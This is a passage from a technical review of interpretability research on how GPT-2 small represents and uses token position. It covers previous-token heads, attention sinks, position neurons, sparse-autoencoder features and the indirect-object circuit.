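Here W is the matrix through which one head writes to the residual stream, R is the matrix through which a later head reads from it, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the directions were random, C² would average 1/768. L4H11 has the highest-ranked connection into the keys of each of GPT-2 small's five induction heads, and an induction head would read a record of the preceding token through its keys.

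Wang notes that these values show which connections the weights allow, not which ones carry information on a given input. Wang also finds a good deal of redundancy in copying. When a block of random tokens appears twice, the model predicts the second copy much better than the first. Freezing the outputs of the five induction heads at their average values removed 60.8 per cent of that improvement. Freezing a community of 30 heads that includes those five removed 94.7 per cent, although the other 25 have almost no effect individually. This redundancy makes Yedidia's explanation for the doubling more plausible but does not test it.

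The map of connections to W_pos fits his account less well. Heads in layers 1 and 2 tend to read the directions of W_pos, while almost all the others avoid them. This makes sense for L2H2 and L4H11, but L3H3 is supposed to work like L2H2, and its layer mostly avoids W_pos. Layer 0 also mostly avoids W_pos, even though its heads' kernels clearly depend on it. The map pools query, key and value connections for a whole layer, so a single head may differ from the others in its layer.

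Wang also deleted the two leading principal directions of W_pos from the residual stream before every layer. This removed 31.3 per cent of GPT-2 small's improvement on repeated text, while deleting two random directions removed 0.2 per cent. The loss seems small if copying relies on the early heads and those heads rely on the main circle of the helix. The heads may also use weaker position directions. Alternatively, the two leading directions, which describe all 1,024 positions, may not be the most useful ones over the 257 positions in Wang's prompts.

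In the workshop paper *Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers*, Thornton (2026) looks for heads whose average attention depends almost entirely on the distance between tokens. Seven heads in GPT-2 small qualify, including L4H11. Replacing the attention of the six strongest, including L4H11, with fixed patterns raised perplexity by only 0.3 per cent on six test texts. So on ordinary text, the model could do almost as well if L4H11 used a fixed pattern. Six of the seven heads are in layers 0 and 4, so at most one of L2H2 and L3H3 is on the list, which is consistent with their messier patterns.

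A head can use token content and still have a fixed average attention pattern. Thornton's strongest example is L0H1, which attends to duplicate tokens. At most positions the only match is the current token, so the head's average pattern looks positional. L4H11 could likewise depend on token content and still attend to the previous token almost every time.

### A test to separate position from content

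Song and Zhong attribute attention to nearby tokens to the position–position part of the score. In Yedidia's account, too, positional scores rise toward recent tokens. But in many of the heads Song and Zhong studied, the positional part is highest at the current token, so position alone would make the head attend to the current token. A previous-token head therefore needs something to suppress attention to the current token, and Yedidia attributes this suppression to a content–content term.

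One could split L2H2's scores into the four parts and check which contains the dip. A more direct test would replace only the content in the current token's key with that of an unrelated token, leaving the key's position signal and the query unchanged. If Yedidia is right, the dip should disappear and L2H2 should attend mostly to the current token, whereas the dip should remain if it is positional.

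The equivalent test for L4H11 would change the query by replacing what the six early heads wrote at the current position with what they wrote in another text with a different previous token. If L4H11 stopped attending to the previous token, it must have been using the copied token information. If its attention stayed the same, position would be the better explanation.

Until someone runs such tests, some parts of Yedidia's account deserve more confidence than others. The averaging result is easy to check and leaves little doubt that the model doesn't need exact values in W_pos. The raw scores of six heads and the failure on repeated tokens support the proposed mechanism of the early heads, though this evidence comes mostly from plots of individual prompts. The idea that L4H11 combines their signals rests on fewer experiments and has no worked-out mechanism. No refereed paper appears to have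 replicated any of these experiments.

### A previous-token head in a two-layer model

The simpler design, in which the query points directly to the previous position, seems to occur elsewhere. The blog post *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* examines a two-layer model without MLPs, whose head L0H3 attends to the previous token. The post runs sequences of random tokens through the model with only position embeddings, with only token embeddings, and with both.

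With position embeddings alone, a query at position 8 gave its highest score to position 7, followed by positions 6 and 8 with roughly equal scores. A query that points directly at its target should produce a symmetrical peak like this one, whereas L2H2's scores keep rising past the previous token except for the dip. Adding the token embeddings smoothed the peak. Most of the attention then went to position 7 and to the marker at position 0, and positions 6 and 8 got about 0.07 each.

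Another head in the same layer attends mainly to the token two back. Using position embeddings alone, it gave 0.59 of its attention to that token, 0.28 to the previous token and about 0.10 to the token three back. L2H2's method of suppressing the current token could not produce this pattern, because it only moves the peak back by one place.

According to a companion post, *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model*, this model's position embeddings also form a helix, so their shape does not determine how a head will use them. The depth of the head may matter more, since L0H3 reads the position embeddings before any other head has added to them. The test also used a very early position, where the two-layer model's position embeddings are longer than at later positions, so the head may not be as precise at position 800.

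The two-layer model's previous-token head cannot look back from position 1 to position 0 using position embeddings alone. The model also fails to copy pairs of tokens that start at position 0. When a pair stood at positions 1 and 2 and its first token appeared again later, the model gave the second token an average probability of 0.055. When the pair started at position 0 instead, that probability fell to 0.0000072. The blog post doesn't claim that the head's failure causes the copying failure, and suggests that the model may not have learned to work without the usual marker at the start of its input.

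## How the first position draws attention

The first position drew much of the previous-token head's attention in the two-layer model, and it draws attention even more strongly in GPT-2 small. On short texts, it receives more than half of all attention in the middle and late layers, regardless of which token is there.

### Sinks and very large activations

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such a position an attention sink in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted to run language models on very long texts while storing keys and values for only the most recent tokens. With just the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, Llama-2-13B's perplexity was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their meaning. Xiao and colleagues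 attribute the sink to softmax, which makes the attention weights sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant. They argue that the surplus weight goes to the first few tokens because every later token can attend to them.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, connected attention sinks to a few very large values in the residual stream, often thousands of times larger than the median. Attention concentrates on the tokens that carry these massive activations, and in GPT-2 only the first token carries them. Sun, Chen and colleagues credit Timkey and van Schijndel with reporting in 2021 values of up to 3,000 in GPT-2, and Heimersheim and Turner with noticing in 2023 that the first token's vector grows much faster than the others.

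Dial (2025) reports in an unrefereed forum post, *the curious case of the bos token*, that the largest of these numbers in GPT-2 small is coordinate 447, which reaches about 3,000 at the first position. LayerNorm divides the vector by the standard deviation of its coordinates. If one coordinate is 3,000 and the other 767 are small, the standard deviation is about 3,000/√768, or 108. Dividing by 108 leaves coordinate 447 at about 28 and shrinks the rest almost to zero. Dial measured a reduction by a factor of roughly 100. The attention blocks therefore receive nearly the same vector at the first position for every text.

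### A score term shared by all queries

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink to particular weights. Their account depends on the bias vectors that each head adds to its queries and keys, b_Q and b_K. With x_i for the normalised vector at position i, the full score is

8 × score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) + (W_Q x_i) · b_K + b_Q · (W_K x_j) + b_Q · b_K

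The two terms that contain b_K have the same value for every key, so they cancel in softmax. That leaves the comparison between the two vectors and

Δ_j = b_Q · (W_K x_j)

which raises or lowers key j's score by the same amount for every query. A term of this kind makes L0H1 and L0H7 favour recent tokens, as Kamoda and colleagues found. In later layers, it favours the first position instead.

Δ_j also equals g · x_j, where g = W_Kᵀ b_Q is a fixed vector of 768 numbers for each head. A position gets a high Δ if its vector is large in the coordinates where g is large and has the same sign there. Ran-Milo and colleagues computed Δ for all 96 heads in layers 3 to 10, which they number 4 to 11. The values for position 0 were much higher than those for all other positions and clearly separate from them.

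A moderate lead in Δ is enough to make position 0 an attention sink. Suppose position 0 leads each of 30 otherwise equal tokens by 29. Its weight is then e^(29/8), or about 38, times that of any one of them, so it receives 56 per cent of the attention.

### Effective positional encoding

The high Δ could come from the first token or from its position embedding. To separate the two, Ran-Milo and colleagues defined the effective positional encoding (EPE) of position i as

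EPE_i = p_i + MLP₀(p_i)

where MLP₀ is the MLP in layer 0. This is what the residual stream would contain after layer 0 if there were no token embedding, attention or LayerNorm. It comes from the weights alone, unlike Yedidia's extended positional embeddings, which require a prompt.

The position embedding p_0 already lies far from the helix. Most coordinates of EPE_0 are close to zero, but coordinates 138, 378 and 447 are each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. The entries of g also tend to be largest in these three coordinates. Across the 96 heads, the key that EPE_0 produces points in much the same direction as the query bias, while the keys from other positions' EPEs tend to point away from it. The query bias therefore raises the attention score of the first position and tends to lower the scores of the rest.

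How well the EPE represents the real position signal depends on how much of layer 0 is included. Ran-Milo and colleagues ran the MLP on token embeddings with and without the position embedding added, and compared the difference between the two outputs with the EPE. The median cosine similarity was above 0.82 at every position and above 0.99 at position 0. When they included layer 0's attention and LayerNorm, the median at position 0 fell to 0.76, which means that EPE_0's direction accounts for only about 58 per cent of the squared length of the real signal. The EPE captures the signal's main direction, but Ran-Milo and colleagues are generous in calling the two roughly equivalent.

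Dial's measurements also complicate the role of the first MLP, because he attributes the growth of coordinate 447 mainly to the MLP in layer 2. The two accounts are compatible if layer 0 writes a smaller version of the pattern and a later MLP amplifies it. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that later MLPs process position embeddings in a similar way, but more weakly. They do not report how large the three coordinates are after each layer, which would show where most of the growth happens.

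### Removing and moving the signal

To test the circuit, Ran-Milo and colleagues changed GPT-2 small while it processed 300 texts: 100 natural-language examples from SST-2, 100 mathematical problems from GSM8K and 100 programming tasks from HumanEval. They cut each text to 40 tokens and averaged the attention from the last 20 tokens to position 0 over all heads in layers 3 to 10. Evenly spread attention would give an average of 0.034.

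| Change to the model | Attention to position 0 | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 | 45% |
| Replace p_0 with p_1 | 0.017 | 3% |
| Swap the EPE directions of positions 0 and 1 | 0.035 | 6% |
| Swap the raw position embedding directions | 0.557 | 99% |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 | 100% |
| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 | 50% |
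| Remove all position embeddings | 0.099 | 18% |
| Zero the key weights for coordinates 138, 378 and 447 | 0.367 | 65% |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 | 100% |

Removing the first token's embedding had almost no effect, which rules out the token's identity as the cause. Replacing p_0 with p_1 nearly eliminated the sink, so the causal mask alone can't cause it either. The mask was unchanged, so position 0 was still the only position that every token could attend to and the only one that could attend only to itself, yet it received only half the attention it would get from an even split.

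The two swaps are easy to misread, because Ran-Milo and colleagues made both of them in the first MLP's output rather than at the input. Let m_0 and m_1 be that output at positions 0 and 1, and let u_0 and u_1 be the directions to swap, each scaled to length 1. With α = m_0 · u_0, the swap is

m_0 ← m_0 − αu_0 + αu_1
m_1 ← m_1 + αu_0 − αu_1

Swapping the EPE directions reduced attention to position 0 to about an even share, even though the stream there still contained p_0 from the input. Later layers therefore need the direction that the MLP writes in order to form the sink, and p_0 alone is not enough. Ran-Milo and colleagues report that transplanting this signal moves the sink to the new position, although their table records only the loss of the sink at position 0.

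Swapping the raw directions is a weaker control than it looks, because if the MLP's output has only a small component along p_0, then α is small and the swap changes very little. Ran-Milo and colleagues do not report α for either swap. The result does not show that the raw embedding is unimportant as an input to the MLP, since replacing p_0 with p_1 in that input had the largest effect.

Skipping the MLPs halved the sink, but it also removed much of the model's computation, so the result is weak evidence about the layer 0 MLP specifically. The remaining half is harder to explain, because the sink almost disappeared when the MLPs ran and only the EPE directions were swapped. Perhaps p_0, which has unusually high variance, can attract attention by itself when no MLP output competes with it in the stream.

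The results for the key weights support the role of the three large coordinates, but three random coordinates are a weak comparison. LayerNorm leaves most of position 0's coordinates close to zero, so the weights that multiply them can have little effect. Dial instead increased coordinate 447 slightly after normalisation, using one short prompt. Attention to the first position rose for 99.9 per cent of the heads and query positions from layer 4 to layer 11.

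### The part the circuit leaves out

Without query biases, the first position still gets 0.251 of the attention, about seven times an even share. The comparison term, (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j), must therefore favour it as well, probably because the queries have much in common. Dial found that from layer 4 onwards, almost all of them have a positive dot product with the key weights for coordinate 447. If the vectors x_i share a constant component c, then W_Q c acts as a second query bias that setting b_Q to zero does not remove. Subtracting each head's average query would remove both biases. If the sink then disappeared, the description of the circuit would only need to define the query bias more broadly.

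The 40-token texts are another limitation. In the earlier example, a lead of 29 in Δ gave position 0 a weight of 56 per cent against 30 other tokens. Against 1,000 tokens, the same lead would give it less than 4 per cent. Ran-Milo and colleagues say that other lengths gave qualitatively equivalent results, but they publish figures only for 40 tokens. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) count a head as having a sink if it gives the first token more than 0.3 of its attention on average. They found that fewer heads meet this threshold as inputs get longer.

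The circuit is also specific to this kind of model, as Ran-Milo and colleagues (ACL 2026) stress. Llama models have neither query biases nor a matrix like W_pos, yet they develop strong sinks. Gu and colleagues trained small models with several position methods and found sinks in all of them, including a model with no position embeddings, where 20 per cent of heads had sinks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports sinks in models with no MLPs.

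In the Llama and Qwen models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues examined, at least 98 per cent of vocabulary items acquire massive activations at position 0. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to its vector in every text, and an early MLP amplifies the result. The causal mask sets the first position apart in these models, as p_0 does in GPT-2 small. The resulting vector can be the same across prompts. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.2-3B the vector at position 0 has a length of about 594 from layer 5 to layer 20, with no variation across eight prompts that began with the same marker.

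A prompt of one repeated token shows the difference, because the mask alone does not distinguish the copies. Gu and colleagues found that no heads in their Mistral and LLaMA models kept a sink on such prompts. In GPT-2 XL, 62 per cent of heads did, compared with 77 per cent on ordinary text. This result is expected if the sink in the GPT-2 family comes from p_0.

### What the sink is for

Ran-Milo and colleagues explain how GPT-2 small forms a sink but make no claim about its purpose. In Xiao and colleagues' view, the sink lets a head do nothing. A head that puts its attention on a token whose value vector is close to zero adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Consistent with this view, Dial found that value vectors in GPT-2 small's middle layers are much shorter at position 0 than at other positions.

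Gu and colleagues tested softmax's role in creating sinks in small LLaMA-style models. When they replaced softmax with sigmoid weights that need not sum to 1, the share of heads with a sink fell from 18 per cent to 0.4 per cent, and the loss did not get worse. In another model, they gave each head a spare learned key whose value was fixed at zero. The spare key became a sink in 73 per cent of heads, and the first token was no longer a sink in any head. This is good evidence that surplus attention causes sinks, at least in models of that design.

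Sun, Chen and colleagues see the sink as a way to add a constant. Its value vector is short but not necessarily zero, so if every token attends to it by about the same amount, the head adds nearly the same small vector everywhere, much like a bias. In LLaMA2-7B, setting four massive activations to zero destroyed the model's performance, while fixing them at their average values made no difference. The model therefore depends on these activations, but they can be constant. This doesn't establish that the added vector is useful, because zeroing the activations also sends attention to other tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each head. It performed as well as the standard model and developed no massive activations, which fits either view.

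Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of sink in image models in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*. Some had values close to zero, and others added a substantial shared vector to many positions. Such a vector can spread information about the whole image because every position in those models can attend to every other. Position 0 in GPT-2 small can't do this because the mask stops it from receiving anything from later tokens. A head can still send a signal by varying how much attention it gives to a constant vector, as L1H3, L1H8 and L2H7 do when they rewrite position.

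Another proposal is that sinks stop repeated averaging from making the tokens' vectors too similar. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) objects that existing results leave out parts of the transformer and do not exclude other patterns, such as each token attending to itself. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggest instead that sinks bias some heads towards nearby tokens. They also found that adding a gate that scales each head's output according to the current vector removed the sinks with little effect on perplexity. This does not contradict *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026). That paper's claim concerns certain tasks and softmax attention, and a gate provides another way to switch a head off.

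Fesser and colleagues set the sink's value to zero in image models without changing the attention weights. This barely affected the models when the sink was of the null kind, but it did affect them when the sink added a shared vector. The same test could help decide whether position 0 in GPT-2 small acts as a null or adds a constant, but nobody appears to have published that test for this model.

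## Neurons and sparse-autoencoder features that respond to position

The MLP in layer 0 helps create the attention sink at position 0, and GPT-2-type models also contain neurons that respond to later positions. Each MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, each of which computes one number from the vector at its position. By training sparse autoencoders on the model's vectors, researchers have also found features that similarly depend on position.

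### How a neuron picks out a range of positions

A neuron takes the dot product of the normalised vector x with its input weights w, adds a bias b and applies a nonlinear function σ:

a = σ(w · x + b)

The block then multiplies the neuron's output weights by a and adds the result to the residual stream. In GPT-2, σ is the GELU function, which leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values between −0.17 and 0, so a neuron is effectively on when w · x + b is positive.

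In layer 0, x still contains the position embedding, so the sum includes w · p_i. If the position embeddings lie on a circle, this dot product is a cosine wave, and the neuron's input is

A cos(ω(i − m)) + b

Here m is the position that w points towards, and A depends on the circle's radius and on how much of w lies in the circle's plane. Suppose again that a full turn takes 500 positions, with m = 200 and A = 2. The bias then sets the width of the range.

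| Bias b | Neuron is on at positions | Highest input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 to 324 | 2 |
| −1 | 117 to 283 | 1 |
| −1.9 | 175 to 225 | 0.1 |

Each range recurs 500 positions later, around position 700. The helix's climb can remove the repeat, as it can for attention scores.

The token can easily change a narrow range, because its embedding also contributes to w · x. With the bias at −1.9, a token that adds 0.5 widens the range from 51 positions to 127, and one that subtracts 0.5 keeps the neuron off at every position. A neuron can therefore respond to the same narrow range in all texts only if the token embedding barely affects w · x. This is possible in GPT-2 small because the position embeddings lie mostly outside the strong token directions.

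### Finding position neurons

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for such neurons in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT models have learned position embeddings like GPT-2's, but accept 2,048 tokens and use ReLU, which turns every negative input into exactly zero. For each neuron, they measured f_i, the share of texts in which it is on at position i, and f, the average of f_i over all T positions. They then computed the mutual information between position and activation:

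I = (1/T) Σ_i [f_i log(f_i / f) + (1 − f_i) log((1 − f_i) / (1 − f))]

This is zero if the neuron is on equally often at every position. Voita and colleagues selected neurons with I above 0.05.

Another possible measure is the share of a neuron's variance that position explains. To get it, one averages the activation at each position over many texts and divides the variance of those averages by the total variance. The two measures can give very different results. A neuron that is on 70 per cent of the time in the first half of the input and 30 per cent in the second has a mutual information of about 0.08 and passes the threshold, although position explains only 16 per cent of the variance in whether it is on. If a neuron is on at exactly the first ten positions of every text, position explains all of its variance, but its mutual information is only about 0.03, so it fails.

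The threshold alone doesn't support Voita and colleagues' statement that the selected neurons depend on position rather than content. The plots of individual neurons are better evidence. Some neurons are on throughout certain ranges of positions and off elsewhere, and the ranges are the same for Wikipedia articles, mathematical problems and computer code.

The clearest set is ten neurons in layer 1 of the 125-million-parameter OPT model, which switch on and off repeatedly along the input. Their ranges are similar but shifted, and together they cover all positions, though removing any one neuron would leave a gap. OPT models below 6.7 billion parameters have many of these oscillatory neurons, while the larger ones have none and rely on neurons with broader ranges. Position neurons occur in the first third of the network and again in the later layers, where their patterns are weaker.

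The OPT 125M result is surprising because the cosine similarities between that model's position embeddings show no regular oscillation. But cosine similarity combines all 768 dimensions, and a neuron responds to a single direction, along which the embeddings can oscillate even if their cosine similarities do not. The ten neurons also come after layer 0, which could have changed the position signal before it reached them.

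In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to Stanford's retrained versions of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, five of each. They were looking for universal neurons, which respond to the same inputs in models trained from different random starting weights. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four, then subtracted a baseline correlation obtained by randomly mixing the neurons. About 4.2 per cent of the neurons in the small model, or roughly 1,530 of 36,864, had an average excess correlation above 0.5.

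Gurnee and colleagues found position neurons among the universal neurons, mostly in layers 0 to 2 and with various patterns. They plot 20 from one of the small models but give no total. The small models have GPT-2 small's architecture but not its weights, and their helices look different. Neither paper counts the position neurons in OpenAI's GPT-2 small.

These neurons are slightly puzzling because, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, the model could have put the same information directly into the position embeddings, with less variation from token to token. One possible explanation, which nobody appears to have tested, is that a layer 0 neuron can give later layers a sharp boundary without disturbing the smooth curve that produces the first layer's kernels. Anything in W_pos affects the first layer's attention, while the neuron's output reaches only the later layers.

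A neuron can also depend on word order without tracking absolute position. Gurnee and colleagues found one that activates almost exclusively when the previous token contains a comma. They reran their tests for single-token neurons with the labels shifted by one place and found many more neurons of this kind, most often in layers 4 to 6. An earlier attention head must have copied the previous token's identity forward for these neurons to respond to it.

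### Position features in a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train on a model's vectors. It has many more units than the vector has numbers, but uses only a few at a time. For an input x, a standard SAE computes

f_k = ReLU(w_k · x + b_k)
x̂ = Σ_k f_k d_k + c

Each f_k is the activation of one feature, d_k is that feature's direction, and c is a constant vector. Training minimises the difference between x and the reconstruction x̂ plus a penalty on the sum of the activations. A feature has the same form as a neuron, so it can turn a smooth position curve into a range of positions where it is active in the same way.

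In *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, Chughtai and Lau (2024) studied an SAE with 24,576 features, trained on the summed token and position embeddings that enter GPT-2 small's first layer. The SAE's training texts were 128 tokens long, so Chughtai and Lau could run it on all of the roughly 6.4 million token-position pairs and average each feature's activation over all tokens at each position.

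In this informal, unrefereed research note, only about 50 features had a high average activation at any position. Their activations hardly varied with the token, while nearly all the other features depended only on the token. Before the ReLU, each position feature followed a roughly sinusoidal curve that rose above zero only once within the 128 positions. Each of the first few positions had one or more dedicated features, and features for later positions covered longer ranges. This matches the shape of W_pos, whose early rows are the most widely spaced.

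A simple example helps explain why an SAE uses so many features for a curve that mostly lies in three dimensions. An idealised SAE has n directions evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. It needs two features to exactly reconstruct a point halfway between adjacent directions, and using only one leaves some error.

| Directions | Sum of activations, exact reconstruction | Error with one feature |
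|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.414 | 0.707 |
| 10 | 1.051 | 0.309 |
| 50 | 1.002 | 0.063 |
| 200 | 1.0001 | 0.016 |

Going from 4 directions to 10 greatly reduces both the penalty and the error, so training favours an SAE that splits the circle into ranges. The ranges overlap because most points are best reconstructed from two neighbouring features. Going beyond 50 directions brings little further improvement, and the SAE can use the spare features for tokens instead. Chughtai and Lau give a related reason why the SAE doesn't learn one feature per position: adjacent position embeddings are so similar that the sparsity penalty discourages separate features for them.

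### Explanation or artefact

Each feature has a simple and accurate description, such as "on from position 60 to position 70", but a list of such descriptions does not show that the features' directions lie in order along a curve, or how far apart two positions are along it. One could recover the curve from the directions d_k, but Chughtai and Lau do not regard a large matrix of directions as an explanation either. They expect the number of position features to change predictably with the size of the SAE. If so, the curve is a property of GPT-2 small, while the number of pieces it is divided into and their boundaries depend partly on the SAE.

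SAE features of all kinds vary between training runs. EleutherAI, a research group, trained two SAEs on the same data in the same order but with different random starting weights, and found that they shared about 53 per cent of their features. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* (2025), an unrefereed forum post, reports that two SAEs with different starting weights for layer 8 of GPT-2 small shared 55 per cent of their features at a size of 12,288 features and 83 per cent at 3,072. Changing the training text from OpenWebText to TinyStories reduced the overlap to 15 per cent.

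*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) argues that researchers should aim for SAEs that converge on equivalent features in independent runs, and proposes a score for measuring this. Such scores are hard to interpret when the embeddings lie on a curve. On a perfect circle, 50 evenly spaced directions work equally well after any rotation, so two SAEs could place the boundaries between features differently. Yet each direction in one SAE would be within 3.6 degrees of a direction in the other, a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, so the features would look identical if only their directions were compared. The real W_pos is less symmetrical, and its widely spaced early positions may lead different SAEs to the same features.

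Another artefact appears when the input is longer than the SAE's training texts. Beyond position 127, the position features that Chughtai and Lau studied become active again, as if the text had returned to an earlier position. One would expect this from thresholds on wavy curves, since the SAE was not trained on the later parts of those curves. Token features also fail. For example, one that should respond to arrows, such as "->", also responds to the word piece "leep" late in the text. The SAE's reconstruction error exceeds that of a random vector of similar length.

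This complicates the main position result in the 2025 forum post. For each layer of GPT-2 small, the post averages the activations of all features in an SAE at each of 1,024 positions. In most layers, the average rose and fell about twice over the length of the input, which the post interprets as a sign of the helix's two turns. In layers 1 to 3, it rose and fell four times. Setting the position embeddings to zero or shuffling them made the pattern disappear.

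The position embeddings therefore cause the waves, but the SAEs were trained mostly on sequences of 128 tokens, and the waves extend far beyond that. They could partly reflect features becoming active again at positions that were absent from the SAEs' training data. A change in the balance of features could also double the frequency without any change in the position signal. If one feature follows the positive half of a cosine wave and another follows the negative half with its sign reversed, their sum is |cos ωi|, which has twice as many peaks as the original wave.

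The forum post proposes instead that a separate set of position features emerges in the early layers, producing the doubling and a split between features with high and low activations. The author calls this speculative and says the split could come from single-token features. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, an analysis of 3.5 million features in five models, finds that features for a single word and its variants concentrate in layer 0. This makes the alternative more plausible but is not conclusive, because the post's split is clearest in layers 2 and 3.

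### Position in the output of attention heads

In layer 0, an SAE receives the position embeddings directly. In later layers, position may arrive through attention heads, including the five heads in layers 1 and 2 that write new position signals. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the combined head outputs of every layer in GPT-2 small. They split each feature's direction into 12 parts, one per head, and used the parts' lengths to estimate how much each head contributes to the feature. They inspected the ten features most strongly associated with each of the 144 heads.

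The feature families that Kissane and colleagues describe include induction, local context, the topic of the text, duplicate tokens and succession (such as predicting "17" after "16"). None of these families is defined by absolute position. This is weak evidence against position features, because they did not expect their list to be complete and judged features mainly from the texts that activate each one most. In those texts, a feature active between positions 300 and 400 would appear to respond to a mixture of unrelated words, and its pattern would be visible only in a plot of activation against position.

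An SAE may also leave part of a position signal in its reconstruction error. Kissane and colleagues replaced each layer's attention output with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's performance survived, on a scale where removing the output counts as zero. The layer 0 SAE scored 99 per cent with an average of 3 active features, while the layer 1 SAE scored 78 per cent with 20. Four of the five heads that write position are in layer 1, so part of the 22 per cent loss could come from the SAE failing to reconstruct some of their output. Plotting the reconstruction error against position would be one way to check this.

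Automatic labels cannot replace such plots. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of SAE features, describes one feature from layer 9's attention output as responding to "tokens indicating position or location within a context". The language model GPT-4o mini generated this label. The label could refer to words about location, so it does not establish that the feature depends on a token's position in the input.

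### Correlation, source and effect

A unit whose activation varies with position doesn't necessarily get its position information from W_pos. Voita and colleagues trained two 125-million-parameter models on OpenWebText, one with position embeddings and one without. The model without them still developed many strong position neurons, but no oscillatory ones. The causal mask could explain this difference. A signal proportional to 1/n at position n only falls as the text gets longer, so a neuron that applies a single threshold to it can be on before some point or after it, but cannot switch on and off repeatedly.

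Oscillation is therefore some evidence that a neuron uses the position embeddings, but it is not conclusive, because later neurons can combine several signals and the comparison involved only one model of each kind. The model with position embeddings had no oscillatory neurons after 150,000 batches but had some after 300,000, when the comparison ended, so the model without position embeddings may have needed more training to develop them.

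A unit may be linked to W_pos without affecting the model's predictions. For example, an SAE feature could accurately describe a position signal that no later layer uses.

| Unit | Activation varies with position | Gets its information from W_pos | Model's output depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position neurons in Stanford's GPT-2 small | Yes, mostly in layers 0–2 | Plausible, but no direct test | No separate test |
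| Ten oscillatory neurons in OPT 125M | Yes | Indirect evidence from the model without position embeddings | No test |
| About 50 features of the layer 0 SAE, GPT-2 small | Yes, over the first 128 positions | Yes, since the input contains nothing else that varies with position | No test |
| Average SAE activation, GPT-2 small | Yes | Yes, since the pattern disappears without the position embeddings | No test |

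*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), which examines five GPT-2 models trained from scratch, comes closest to testing whether position neurons affect the model's predictions. Removing the models' universal neurons significantly increased the loss, and those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect on the predictions. But the paper removes universal neurons as a group, and Gurnee and colleagues found that the most common kind in the first two layers responds to single words or word pieces, so the effect may come mostly from those neurons.

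Voita and colleagues found that the output weights of strong position neurons do not seem to promote any meaningful set of next tokens. If these neurons matter, they probably act through later layers. Gurnee and colleagues used a method that could test this, though they applied it to another kind of neuron, in Stanford's GPT-2 medium. They removed the contribution of neuron 3,594 in layer 4 from the input of a single head, L5H0, and left the rest of the model unchanged. When the neuron had been active, removing its contribution reduced the head's attention to the first token and increased the head's output, so the neuron normally helps to switch the head off.

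To find position neurons in GPT-2 small, one would first multiply W_pos by the layer 0 neurons' input weights. This requires only about 3.1 million dot products and no text, and it would show which neurons could respond to position directly. One could then replace each candidate's activation with its average over all positions, first for the whole model and then for individual heads. An increase in the loss would show that the position-dependent part of the neuron's output matters, if a control removed a similar amount of variation from other neurons in the same layer.

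## Position in two known circuits: indirect objects and acronyms

Attention heads provide more direct evidence than neurons that GPT-2 small's predictions depend on position. Researchers have traced the heads involved in two tasks, completing a sentence with the right name and writing a three-letter acronym. For both tasks, they changed the position information these heads pass on and measured the effect on the answer.

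### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small continues prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", and the model preferred the correct name in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 cases. The average logit difference, which is the logarithm of the odds between the two names, was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. The circuit for this task has 26 heads in seven classes. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", while induction heads attend to the token after it, with help from the previous-token heads L2H2 and L4H11. Four S-inhibition heads (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10; the S stands for subject) carry the result to the last token, "to", where it steers the name-mover heads away from "John", so they attend to "Mary" and copy that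 name to the output. Negative name movers lower the correct name's logit, and backup name movers take over if the main ones fail. The circuit keeps 87 per cent of the logit difference when every other head's output is replaced by an average.

### Which name to avoid, and where it stood

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from the name "John" or away from the position where it appeared. In a normal prompt, either signal leads to "Mary". Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by taking the S-inhibition heads' outputs from an altered prompt and inserting them while the model processed the original one. The names below illustrate the six cases.

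| Source of the inserted outputs | Name signal | Position signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | original | original | 3.55 |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | unrelated | original | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary | reversed | original | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | original | reversed | −0.99 |
| Bob and Alice … Bob | unrelated | reversed | −1.96 |
| Mary and John … Mary | reversed | reversed | −3.16 |

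Reversing the name signal alone lowers the odds for "Mary" from about 35 to 1 to 6 to 1. Reversing the position signal alone makes the model prefer "John" by almost 3 to 1. Wang and colleagues summarise the results as

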